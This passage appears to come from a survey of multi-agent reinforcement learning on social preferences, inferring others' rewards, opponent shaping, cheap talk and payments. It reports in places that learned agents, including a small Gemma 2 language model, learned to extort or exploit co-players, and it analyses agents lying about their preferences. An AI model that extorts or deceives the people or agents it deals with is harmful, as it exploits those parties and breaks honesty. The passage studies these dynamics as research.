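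In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents in the same population different social preferences. They measured each agent's share of the rewards as an angle. An agent is at 0° if it earns something while the others earn nothing, at 45° if it earns as much as the others' average, and at 90° if it earns nothing while the others earn something. Each agent had a target angle and lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target.

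They trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples never regrows if someone eats the last one. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. The table gives each population's total return, followed by its equality score, where 1 means that everyone earned the same and 0 that one agent earned everything:

| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
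|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588, 0.90 | −10, 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666, 0.97 | 1, 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553, 0.29 | 564, 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 45° | 764, 0.95 | 6, 0.38 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168, 0.76 | 1,939, 0.87 |

Purely altruistic populations earned high total rewards but divided them very unequally. Because each agent was trained to favour the others' reward, most did the communal work and a few specialised in collecting apples. A mixed population averaging 75° avoided this and earned more than three times as much in Cleanup. Mixing alone was not enough, since mixed populations averaging 45° still failed in Cleanup.

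McKee and colleagues also looked at individual agents in one successful mixed population for each game. Agents with higher targets left more of the last apples alone, kept further away from others while harvesting, and cleaned more of the river. Each agent's reward depended on what the others earned, so its own score gave it information about their rewards. The experiments measured the agents' behavior but didn't test whether an agent could tell a generous partner from a selfish one.

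In an earlier experiment, *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave agents more information by showing each one a running total of everyone's recent rewards. They also made agents lose reward when they were behind the others, which resembles envy, or ahead of them, which resembles guilt. Guilt worked better in Cleanup. Envy worked better in a harvesting game, where one envious agent in five was enough because it punished the others for taking too much. These agents' rewards depended on the others' rewards, which they could also see, so their cooperation doesn't show whether seeing the rewards mattered.

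The experiments from 2015 to 2020 are now dated. Their networks were small and learned each game from scratch. Leibo and colleagues' networks, for example, had two hidden layers of 32 units by default.

A prompt can also change a language model's behavior while the reward stays the same. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group's total score and others to care only about their own. The environment rewarded each agent individually, whatever its instructions, and no agent knew the others' roles. The returns of the two kinds of agents formed a social dilemma in both games tested, so the instructions were enough to produce cooperators and defectors.

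### How much do agents have to share?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure how far a group must move from selfish to shared rewards before cooperation is in every agent's interest. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so rewards range from selfish at s = 1 to shared at s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents. Apart from an overall scale, this is the mixing formula with λ = (1 − s)/s.

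The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent does better by cooperating, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating became the better choice at λ = 2/3, which corresponds to s = 0.6, so each player can keep up to 60% of its own rewards.

The same researchers had introduced the measure for one-shot games in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), where it can be worked out from the payoff table. In a larger Markov game they have to estimate it by training:

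1. They train one agent alone and then add others one at a time, with selfish rewards.
2. They lower s in steps and continue training the same agents at each step.
3. They pick the largest s at which the group's total reward is not statistically worse than the best total at any s.

Starting with selfish policies makes the test harder, because the agents have to unlearn habits. The researchers ran the whole procedure five times for each of three games.

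Commons Harvest has seven agents and patches of apples like those in HarvestPatch. Groups of up to four selfish agents kept the apples growing, but groups of five or more ate them all and the patches died. When the researchers lowered s, the total reward averaged 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so they put the self-interest level between these values. At s = 0.29, an apple that another agent eats is worth about two fifths as much to an agent as one it eats itself.

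In Clean Up, a seven-agent version of the river game, the self-interest level s was between 0.25 and 0.29. At 0.25, another agent's apple is worth half as much as one's own. In one recorded run, an agent spent all its time cleaning and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards. Neither game needed a fully shared reward, which for seven agents means an s of about 0.14.

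The researchers knew the exact reward rule of the third game, Externality Mushrooms, but wrongly expected it to create a dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 split among all five agents, so eating red gives an agent more immediately. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains later from eating green ones, because it shares the reward when others eat the new ones. Sharing rewards therefore didn't raise the total.

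The thresholds depend on the learning algorithm and on which values of s the researchers tried. Agents that went straight from solo training into a full group, without first learning selfish habits, also cooperated at a slightly higher s, though they took longer to start cooperating. The procedure measures the group's total reward and doesn't test what any agent knows about the others.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine environments in which agents can train with individual, shared or partly exchanged rewards, at least 50 times faster than with an earlier set of tools. This should make it easier to check the effect of changing the reward rule in more games.

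### Agents that are unsure how their rewards are linked

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied what the agents knew about the reward rule as well as the rule itself. His training method works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, a program splits the agents into random groups and draws random weights for how the members of each group share rewards.
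2. Each agent receives a noisy copy of the table of weights, along with a measure of how noisy its copy is. The program draws the noise separately for each agent, so one may know the table almost exactly while another knows very little about it.
3. After training, the agents play the original game. Nobody shares rewards, and every agent receives an exact copy of the table that shows this.

Baker reasoned that an agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend or a foe has to watch what the partner does. He cites a 1982 theoretical result by Kreps and colleagues that players in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round will often cooperate if they are unsure of the other's payoffs or strategy.

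In the first test, two agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that had a 10% chance of ending after each round during training. Agents trained with selfish rewards learned to always defect. Agents trained with random reward sharing learned to cooperate, and learned sooner when their view of the sharing table could be noisier. They also reciprocated, defecting more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and saw the table exactly.

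Baker then checked whether it mattered that the two agents knew different things:

| What the two agents saw in training | What they learned |
|---|---|
| The same noisy table | Always to defect |
| Different noisy tables, with equal amounts of noise | To cooperate, but often even with a constant defector |
| Different noisy tables, with different amounts of noise | To cooperate, and to punish defection |

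Agents with identical information about the reward rule did worst. This fits Baker's idea, since an agent can't learn anything more about the reward table from the actions of a partner who has seen the same table. It also shows that symmetric information doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation when both agents know equally little.

In a version with three agents, two played in each round while the third watched. Agents trained with noise defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator, even if they had only watched that opponent play others. Agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

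Noise also helped agents form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose earns 1. Selfish agents never formed teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that mostly lasted the whole episode, and the pairs were more stable with more noise.

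In Oasis, a physics simulation, three agents compete for food that can keep only two of them alive, and they can attack one another. With selfish training, deaths were spread fairly evenly. With the noisiest training, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two allied and kept it away from the food. Agents trained in fixed two-against-one teams controlled the food better than these alliances did.

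Noise made no important difference in the Harvest and Cleanup games, where random sharing was enough for agents to cooperate even when they knew the weights exactly. So cooperation doesn't always require uncertainty about rewards.

The noise covered the whole table, including how much of the others' rewards an agent would itself receive. Agents were unsure of their own rewards as well as their partners', so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two uncertainties. Reciprocity also doesn't require an estimate of the partner's rewards, since an agent can just copy its partner's last move. In the final test, every agent had exact information that its partner was selfish, and the trained pairs still cooperated.

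Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024) studies a related problem in which agents are unsure how far their interests align. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compare agents that receive one another's true rewards with agents that estimate them from their own experience. In two of their three games, the best agents using estimates did as well as those given the true rewards.

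## How can a general-sum agent find out what the others want and will do?

An agent that cannot see the others' rewards can estimate them from its own experience, as some of Mohamed and colleagues' agents did. It can also infer them from the others' actions, influence how the others learn, ask them, or offer them payments and watch what changes. Most of these methods work only if the other agents behave as the method assumes.

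### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy.

Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) point out in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* that every policy is optimal for an agent whose reward is zero everywhere, so a zero reward fits any record of play. To choose among the reward functions, researchers add an assumption, such as that the true rewards make the observed policy much better than the alternatives.

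With several agents, the observer must also make an assumption about how they play together. Two hunters who always hunt stag may each be responding to the other, or they may have agreed to maximise their total catch. Lin and colleagues argue that an observer can't tell which is true from the hunters' actions, and they develop a separate method for each of five such assumptions. The two-player zero-sum case is easier because the game has only one value. In a general-sum game, the same rewards can lead to several equilibria, so it is unclear how likely the observed behaviour is under any given rewards.

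In the small game, suppose agent 1 always plays D and agent 2 always plays L. Agent 2 might prefer L whatever agent 1 does, or it might be a zero-sum opponent, which loses 1 per round by playing L and 2 by playing R. Agent 1 can find out which by switching to U. Once agent 2 expects U, an agent that prefers L keeps playing it, while a zero-sum opponent switches to R to avoid losing 4.

Villin and Dimitrakakis use the same idea, but they change an agent's partners to try to recover each agent's private reward and its altruism level, λ. They assume that agents usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value to the agent and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well.

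Watching one group is not enough to identify an agent's reward, even for an observer who knows λ and β. For any function φ of the state, adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the agent's reward whenever the game moves from state s to s′ leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. Over a whole game, the discounted additions cancel except for the φ term of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect.

Observing an agent with a new partner can help distinguish between reward functions that fit its earlier behaviour equally well. The partner's policy affects which states follow each of the agent's actions, so a mistaken reward function that fits the agent's behaviour with one partner may not fit its behaviour with another. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, in an n-player game, an observer who sees n + 1 agents, each in two groups that differ enough, can recover every λ exactly and every private reward up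 to a constant. In the best case, three groups are enough.

Their practical method first estimates each group's policies from records of play, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to a sensible response to the other agents. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states, scaling the errors so that random guessing scores 1. The error in λ was 0.024 with data from four groups and 0.352 with data from only one. Two earlier methods that learn from a single group had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

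They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom work each shift. After inferring the chefs' private rewards, they built an artificial partner whose altruism they could set. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the partner was almost as helpful as one that knew the true rewards. With rewards inferred by one of the earlier methods, making the partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes hurt. A partner that confuses what people enjoy with how they feel about each other can harm them while trying to help.

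The simulated agents made mistakes in the way the theory assumes, but people may not make mistakes that way. The model also assumes that agents know one another's private rewards and are equally altruistic towards everybody.

An agent may also gain when another agent misreads what it wants. Suppose agent 1 starts the small game with U, then plays U whenever agent 2 has just played L and D whenever agent 2 has just played R. An L-lover with a discount factor of 1/2 plays L at once, earns 1 and ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, it does better by alternating R and L, earning 0 and 1 in turn for a return of about 4.7. Agent 1 then concludes every other round that it is facing an R-lover, and also earns 0 and 1 in turn.

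### Using oneself as the model

People often work out what someone wants by asking what they would want if they were behaving that way. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for two agents that see the whole environment but not each other's goals:

1. Each agent has a neural network that takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal, and gives a probability for each action.
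2. After the other agent moves, the first agent runs the same network from the other's position, with the two goals swapped.
3. It adjusts its guess, usually ten times per move, to make the observed move more likely.
4. It uses the new guess to choose its next action.

In one of their games, two agents collect coins of three colours, and each agent is secretly assigned one of the colours. Both get the same reward, which rises with each coin they collect in their two assigned colours and falls with each coin in the third. Neither agent can work out this shared reward alone, because it depends on a colour that only the other knows.

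Raileanu and colleagues' agents learned to pick up more coins of their partner's colour than of the useless third colour. Agents trained with two rival methods learned to predict their partner's moves without estimating its goal. They predicted about half of the moves correctly, but collected as many useless coins as coins of their partner's colour.

In a competitive game, the agents gathered ingredients for secret recipes that required some of the same scarce items. The new method won 75% to 80% of games against the rivals, but lost heavily to an agent that knew its opponent's recipe. Across three games, it identified the other agent's goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes.

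In all these games, the other agent was the same kind of agent as the one modelling it. In a game where one player opens a door for the other, an agent could predict its partner only after learning both roles. Raileanu and colleagues left partners with different rewards or abilities to future work.

Mohamed and colleagues use a similar idea to estimate rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then uses the same predictor on another agent's experience to estimate what it would have earned in that agent's position. This requires the other agents' observations and actions during training, but not their rewards.

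The estimate is right only if the same reward function applies to every agent, with observations described from each agent's own position. For example, eating an apple must be worth 1 to whoever eats it. The rewards are still general-sum, but because the roles are interchangeable, an agent can use its own reward function to work out another agent's reward.

The agents then use the estimates just as agents that see the true rewards do, for example by giving weight to the others' average reward or penalizing inequality.

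In Escape Room, each of five agents can earn a reward of 10 by leaving through a door, but only while three of them pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best possible total is 10 × 2 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents never pulled the lever. Agents that had learned the door's value from their own exits reached 17.

In Clean Up, agents that cared about the others' true rewards produced the most, 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorer of them earned nothing. The best inequality-averse agents using estimates of those rewards produced about 12% less but split both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

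These agents also estimated how well each of the others would do in future, so an agent that had just cleaned the river did not look poor when apples were about to grow. When agents could see only part of the map, their reward estimates were as accurate as before, but they misjudged one another's prospects from unfamiliar views, saw inequality that wasn't there, and stopped cooperating.

The method also struggled in Commons Harvest, where agents can fire a beam that subtracts 50 from the target's reward. This large penalty dominated what the reward model learned, and agents with the true rewards harvested more.

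Mohamed and colleagues then violated their condition by making an apple worth 2 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. The agents using estimates still shared their returns more evenly than those that saw the true rewards. But no agent, even with the true rewards, learned to leave more apples for those who valued them more. An agent that uses itself as the model for others will misjudge those who like different things.

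### Swapping places and retaliating

An agent that cares about another agent's outcome is easy to exploit. *Cooperation without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in two-player games by having each agent learn a cooperative policy and a hostile policy from its own rewards.

The agent learns to predict the other's response to each action it might take. It then looks up its own value for that outcome, and its own value for the same outcome with the players' places swapped. The cooperative policy maximises the first number plus a multiple of the second, and the hostile policy maximises the first minus a multiple of the second. In one round of a prisoner's dilemma, with correct predictions and a multiple of 1, the numbers are:

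| Agent's action, other's action | Own value | Value with places swapped | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating gives the higher sum and defecting gives the higher difference. The swapped value doesn't have to equal the other player's true payoff. The method also worked when the players' payoffs differed in size, as long as both ranked the four outcomes in the same order.

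The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much worse the other agent's actions are for it than a cooperative partner's would be. When this total passes a threshold, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperates again.

Morri and colleagues paired their agent with one trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two PPO agents defected and together earned 2 per round. An agent that always used the cooperative policy earned 0.7 while the PPO agent earned 3.7. When the agent switched policies, the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even when both agents were learning from scratch.

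Retaliation was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, where the agents mainly have to coordinate their work. The average total was 14 for two PPO agents, 16 with switching and 18 with the purely cooperative policy, with wide variation between runs. During training, the switching agent tried to freeze its partner about 60,000 times, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents trained together.

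Morri and colleagues say their method needs neither the other agent's rewards nor its policy. However, the policy update they give averages over the other agent's policy, so in practice an agent would need to estimate that policy.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

The methods described so far try to work out what another agent wants or will do now. An agent can also consider how its own behaviour will affect what the other learns to do. Choosing actions to influence that learning is called opponent shaping, even when the other agent is a partner.

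Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy in the direction that most increases its own return, as if the other agent's policy were fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary learning step, and it adds a term for how agent 1's policy will influence that step:

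θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' returns, and δ and η are step sizes. The last factor measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains from that.

Foerster and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. In a single round, the extra term is zero, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other does. The term matters only if agents can react to earlier rounds.

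Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and never otherwise. Over a long game, their average rewards per round are:

V₁ = −2 − xy + 2y and V₂ = −2 − y + 2xy

Take x = y = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5:

1. The ordinary term is 0.1 × (−y) = −0.05, so an ordinary learner lowers x to 0.45.
2. Agent 1 gains 2 − x = 1.5 for each unit by which agent 2 raises y. Each unit of x increases agent 2's incentive to raise y by 2.
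3. The extra term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.15, so a LOLA learner raises x to 0.6.

Agent 2 gains from cooperating only when x is above 0.5, so it will learn to cooperate less with the ordinary learner and more with the LOLA learner.

In the 2017 experiments, pairs of LOLA agents with exact calculations learned tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) in 81% of cases and earned −1.06 per round. Pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected and earned −1.98. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the ordinary learner earned −1.54.

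Foerster and colleagues also tested neural networks in the Coin Game. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took every coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate the other player's policy from its actions.

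LOLA needs the other agent's policy, or an estimate of it, as well as the other's rewards, which appear in the formula through V₂, so it is not uncoupled. It also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong if both agents use LOLA.

### Shaping without seeing the other's policy

Later methods remove most of these requirements. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats the other agent's learning as part of the environment. The paper's agent plays a series of games against a learner that updates its policy after each batch. The agent remembers the whole series and learns to maximise its total reward across it, so it can discover that its behaviour in one game affects the learner's in later ones. It doesn't need the learner's policy, rewards or learning rule.

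Such agents learn to extort ordinary learners. In the example above, if agent 1 sets x to 0.6, agent 2's best response is to cooperate every time, because that earns −1.8 instead of −2. Agent 1 then earns −0.6, more than the −1 it would get if both always cooperated.

Two extorters push each other towards full cooperation, since each rewards the other for cooperating more. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, groups of only learning-aware agents got stuck defecting. They cooperated when the group also included ordinary learners, whose presence gave them a reason to try extortion. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that LOLA works for a similar reason, because each LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's policy. If they simulate too many learning steps ahead, LOLA agents try to extort each other and cooperation breaks down.

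In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents don't have to be divided into these two types. They trained neural networks that remember the whole game to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs with random fixed policies. Nobody told the agents which kind they were facing, so they learned to work it out during the game and adapt.

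Adapting within a game makes an agent easy to extort, just as learning between games does, and the agents that Weis and colleagues trained ended up cooperating. The agents learned to defect when they were told who their opponent was, and also when they trained only against another learning agent. As in Baker's experiments, agents cooperated when they had to find out about their partner from its behaviour, and cooperated less when they had more information at the start. These results come from one small game, so they may not hold where identifying a partner is harder.

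The next step was to have a computer search for the learning rule itself. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes an agent's experience after each match and determines how to update its policy. Its inputs are the states, both players' actions, and the agent's own rewards and payoff table, so the finished rule is uncoupled, meaning that it doesn't use the other player's payoffs.

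Lee and colleagues trained the rule on simulated lifetimes of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training was against copies of itself, 40% against ordinary learners and the rest against programs that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. They then added opponents trained specifically to exploit it. In tournaments covering the prisoner's dilemma, Matching Pennies, chicken, the stag hunt and the Coin Game, the rule had the highest average score, ahead of methods that could see their opponents' policies.

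However, when the rule played copies of itself in training, both agents received the average of their two returns. This shared reward may help explain why its score against copies of itself was also the best in the tournament.

Language models can shape opponents too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters. Two copies trained independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting and earned 1 per round. The researchers then gave one copy a running count of past outcomes and updated that copy only after its opponent had completed five rounds of learning. It learned to exploit its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, Matching Pennies and chicken, and to coordinate with it in the stag hunt. Each move was a single word-like token, with no written reasoning, so the experiment is weak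 evidence about how well today's much stronger models could do this.

The methods need different information about the other agent:

| Method | Other agent's rewards | Other agent's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues (LOLA) | Yes | Yes, or an estimate from its actions |
| Meulemans and colleagues | No | No |
| Weis and colleagues | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Only while training the rule | Only while training the rule |
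| Garcia Segura and colleagues | The prompt includes the payoff table | No |

Even the methods that need neither must train against some population of opponents. They may fail against a partner that learns differently, and they cannot shape one that never changes its policy. An agent can also shape its partner without learning what the partner wants. The extorter, for example, only needs to find out that the other agent responds to its threats.

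### Asking

Asking another agent what it wants takes much less effort than inferring its rewards from thousands of games, but the agent may lie. Agents with a shared reward have no reason to lie to each other, so they can believe each other's announcements as long as they use the same words for the same things.

Messages don't help either player in a two-player zero-sum game. The listener can ignore them and the speaker can make them uninformative, so each player can still guarantee itself the payoff it could guarantee without them. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more.

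General-sum games fall between shared-reward and zero-sum games, because only some of a player's announcements are believable. In the battle of the sexes, "I'm going to the opera" is believable, because if the partner believes it and goes to the opera, the speaker wants to go too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, "I'll cooperate" is not believable. A player wants the other to cooperate whether it plans to cooperate or defect, so it would make the same promise either way.

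Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an informed speaker can credibly say when its interests differ slightly from the listener's. Suppose a builder knows how much work a house needs, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. The owner wants to spend exactly that amount, while the builder wants the owner to spend 0.1 more. Each loses the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they prefer.

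The builder can't credibly give an exact figure, because if the owner believed it, the builder would overstate it by 0.1. But it can credibly say whether the job is small, meaning below 0.3, or large. The owner then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the average of each range. A builder whose job needs exactly 0.3 would like the owner to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it is indifferent between the messages. If the job needs less than 0.3, the builder prefers to say "small", and if it needs more, "large".

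These two messages cut the owner's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. The closer the interests, the more the builder can say:

| How much more the builder wants to spend | Most messages it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any number |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the owner nothing |

Even when informative messages are possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the builder says nothing useful and the owner doesn't listen.

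Asking agent 2 what it wants works badly for agent 1 in the small game's two general-sum versions. If agent 1 believes agent 2 is an L-lover, it plays U, and an L-lover gets 1 before the game ends. If agent 1 believes agent 2 is an R-lover, it plays D, and an L-lover gets 1 in every round, for a return of 2. So an L-lover will claim to be an R-lover. A real R-lover earns 2 whatever agent 1 does, so it has no reason to lie, but agent 1 cannot tell its claim from an L-lover's.

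### Paying others to reveal what they want

Payments can reveal preferences that an agent would lie about, because turning down money costs something. Take one round of the small game, and suppose agent 1 announces its action in advance and sticks to it. It can offer agent 2 money to play one action and raise the offer until agent 2 switches. The payment needed shows how much better agent 2 likes the other action. These are agent 2's gains from playing L instead of R:

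| Version | Agent 1 plays U | Agent 1 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 4 | −1 |
| Zero-sum | −4 | 1 |
| L-lover | 1 | 1 |
| R-lover | −1 | −1 |

An L-lover and a zero-sum opponent behave the same way when agent 1 plays D, and both need an offer of just over 1 to switch to R. When agent 1 plays U, the L-lover still needs just over 1 to play R, while the zero-sum opponent needs more than 4 to play L. Each of the four versions gives a different pair of answers. If agent 1 knows only that a gain lies between 0 and 5, it can halve the range with each offer, so ten offers narrow it to a width of about 0.005.

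Payments for agent 2's own actions don't reveal everything about its rewards. If agent 2 also received a bonus of 100 whenever agent 1 played U, every number in the table would stay the same, because the bonus doesn't depend on what agent 2 does. Agent 1 could predict agent 2's actions perfectly without knowing about the bonus, but would badly misjudge which outcome was better for agent 2.

Once someone knows these differences, they can use payments to steer the agents, sometimes for free. In the battle of the sexes, the couple get 2 and 1 at the opera, 1 and 2 at the football, and nothing apart. A friend who wants them to meet at the opera could make two promises:

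- The opera lover gets 1.1 for going to the opera if the other goes to the football.
- The football lover gets 2.1 for going to the opera if the other goes to the football.

Going to the opera is now better for each of them whatever the other does, so they both go. Neither condition for payment is met, and the friend pays nothing. But the friend has to know their payoffs to promise enough, and the couple have to believe that the friend would pay.

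The main objection to learning from payments is that agents may hold out for more. An L-lover that expects rising offers can refuse 1.5 hoping for 3, and agent 1 will then overestimate how much it likes L. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a solution in 1964. The agent names the lowest payment it would accept to play R, and a random draw then sets the offer. If the offer is at least that high, the agent plays R and receives the offer. Otherwise it plays L and receives no payment.

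Naming the true price of 1 is then the L-lover's best choice. If it names 3 and the draw is 2, it misses a payment worth more to it than playing L. If it names 0.5 and the draw is 0.7, it has to give up playing L, which is worth 1 to it, for 0.7. Naming the true price is best only if the answer affects nothing else. An L-lover that expects agent 1 to use the answer in later rounds may still lie, since being mistaken for an R-lover can be worth more than the payment it loses.
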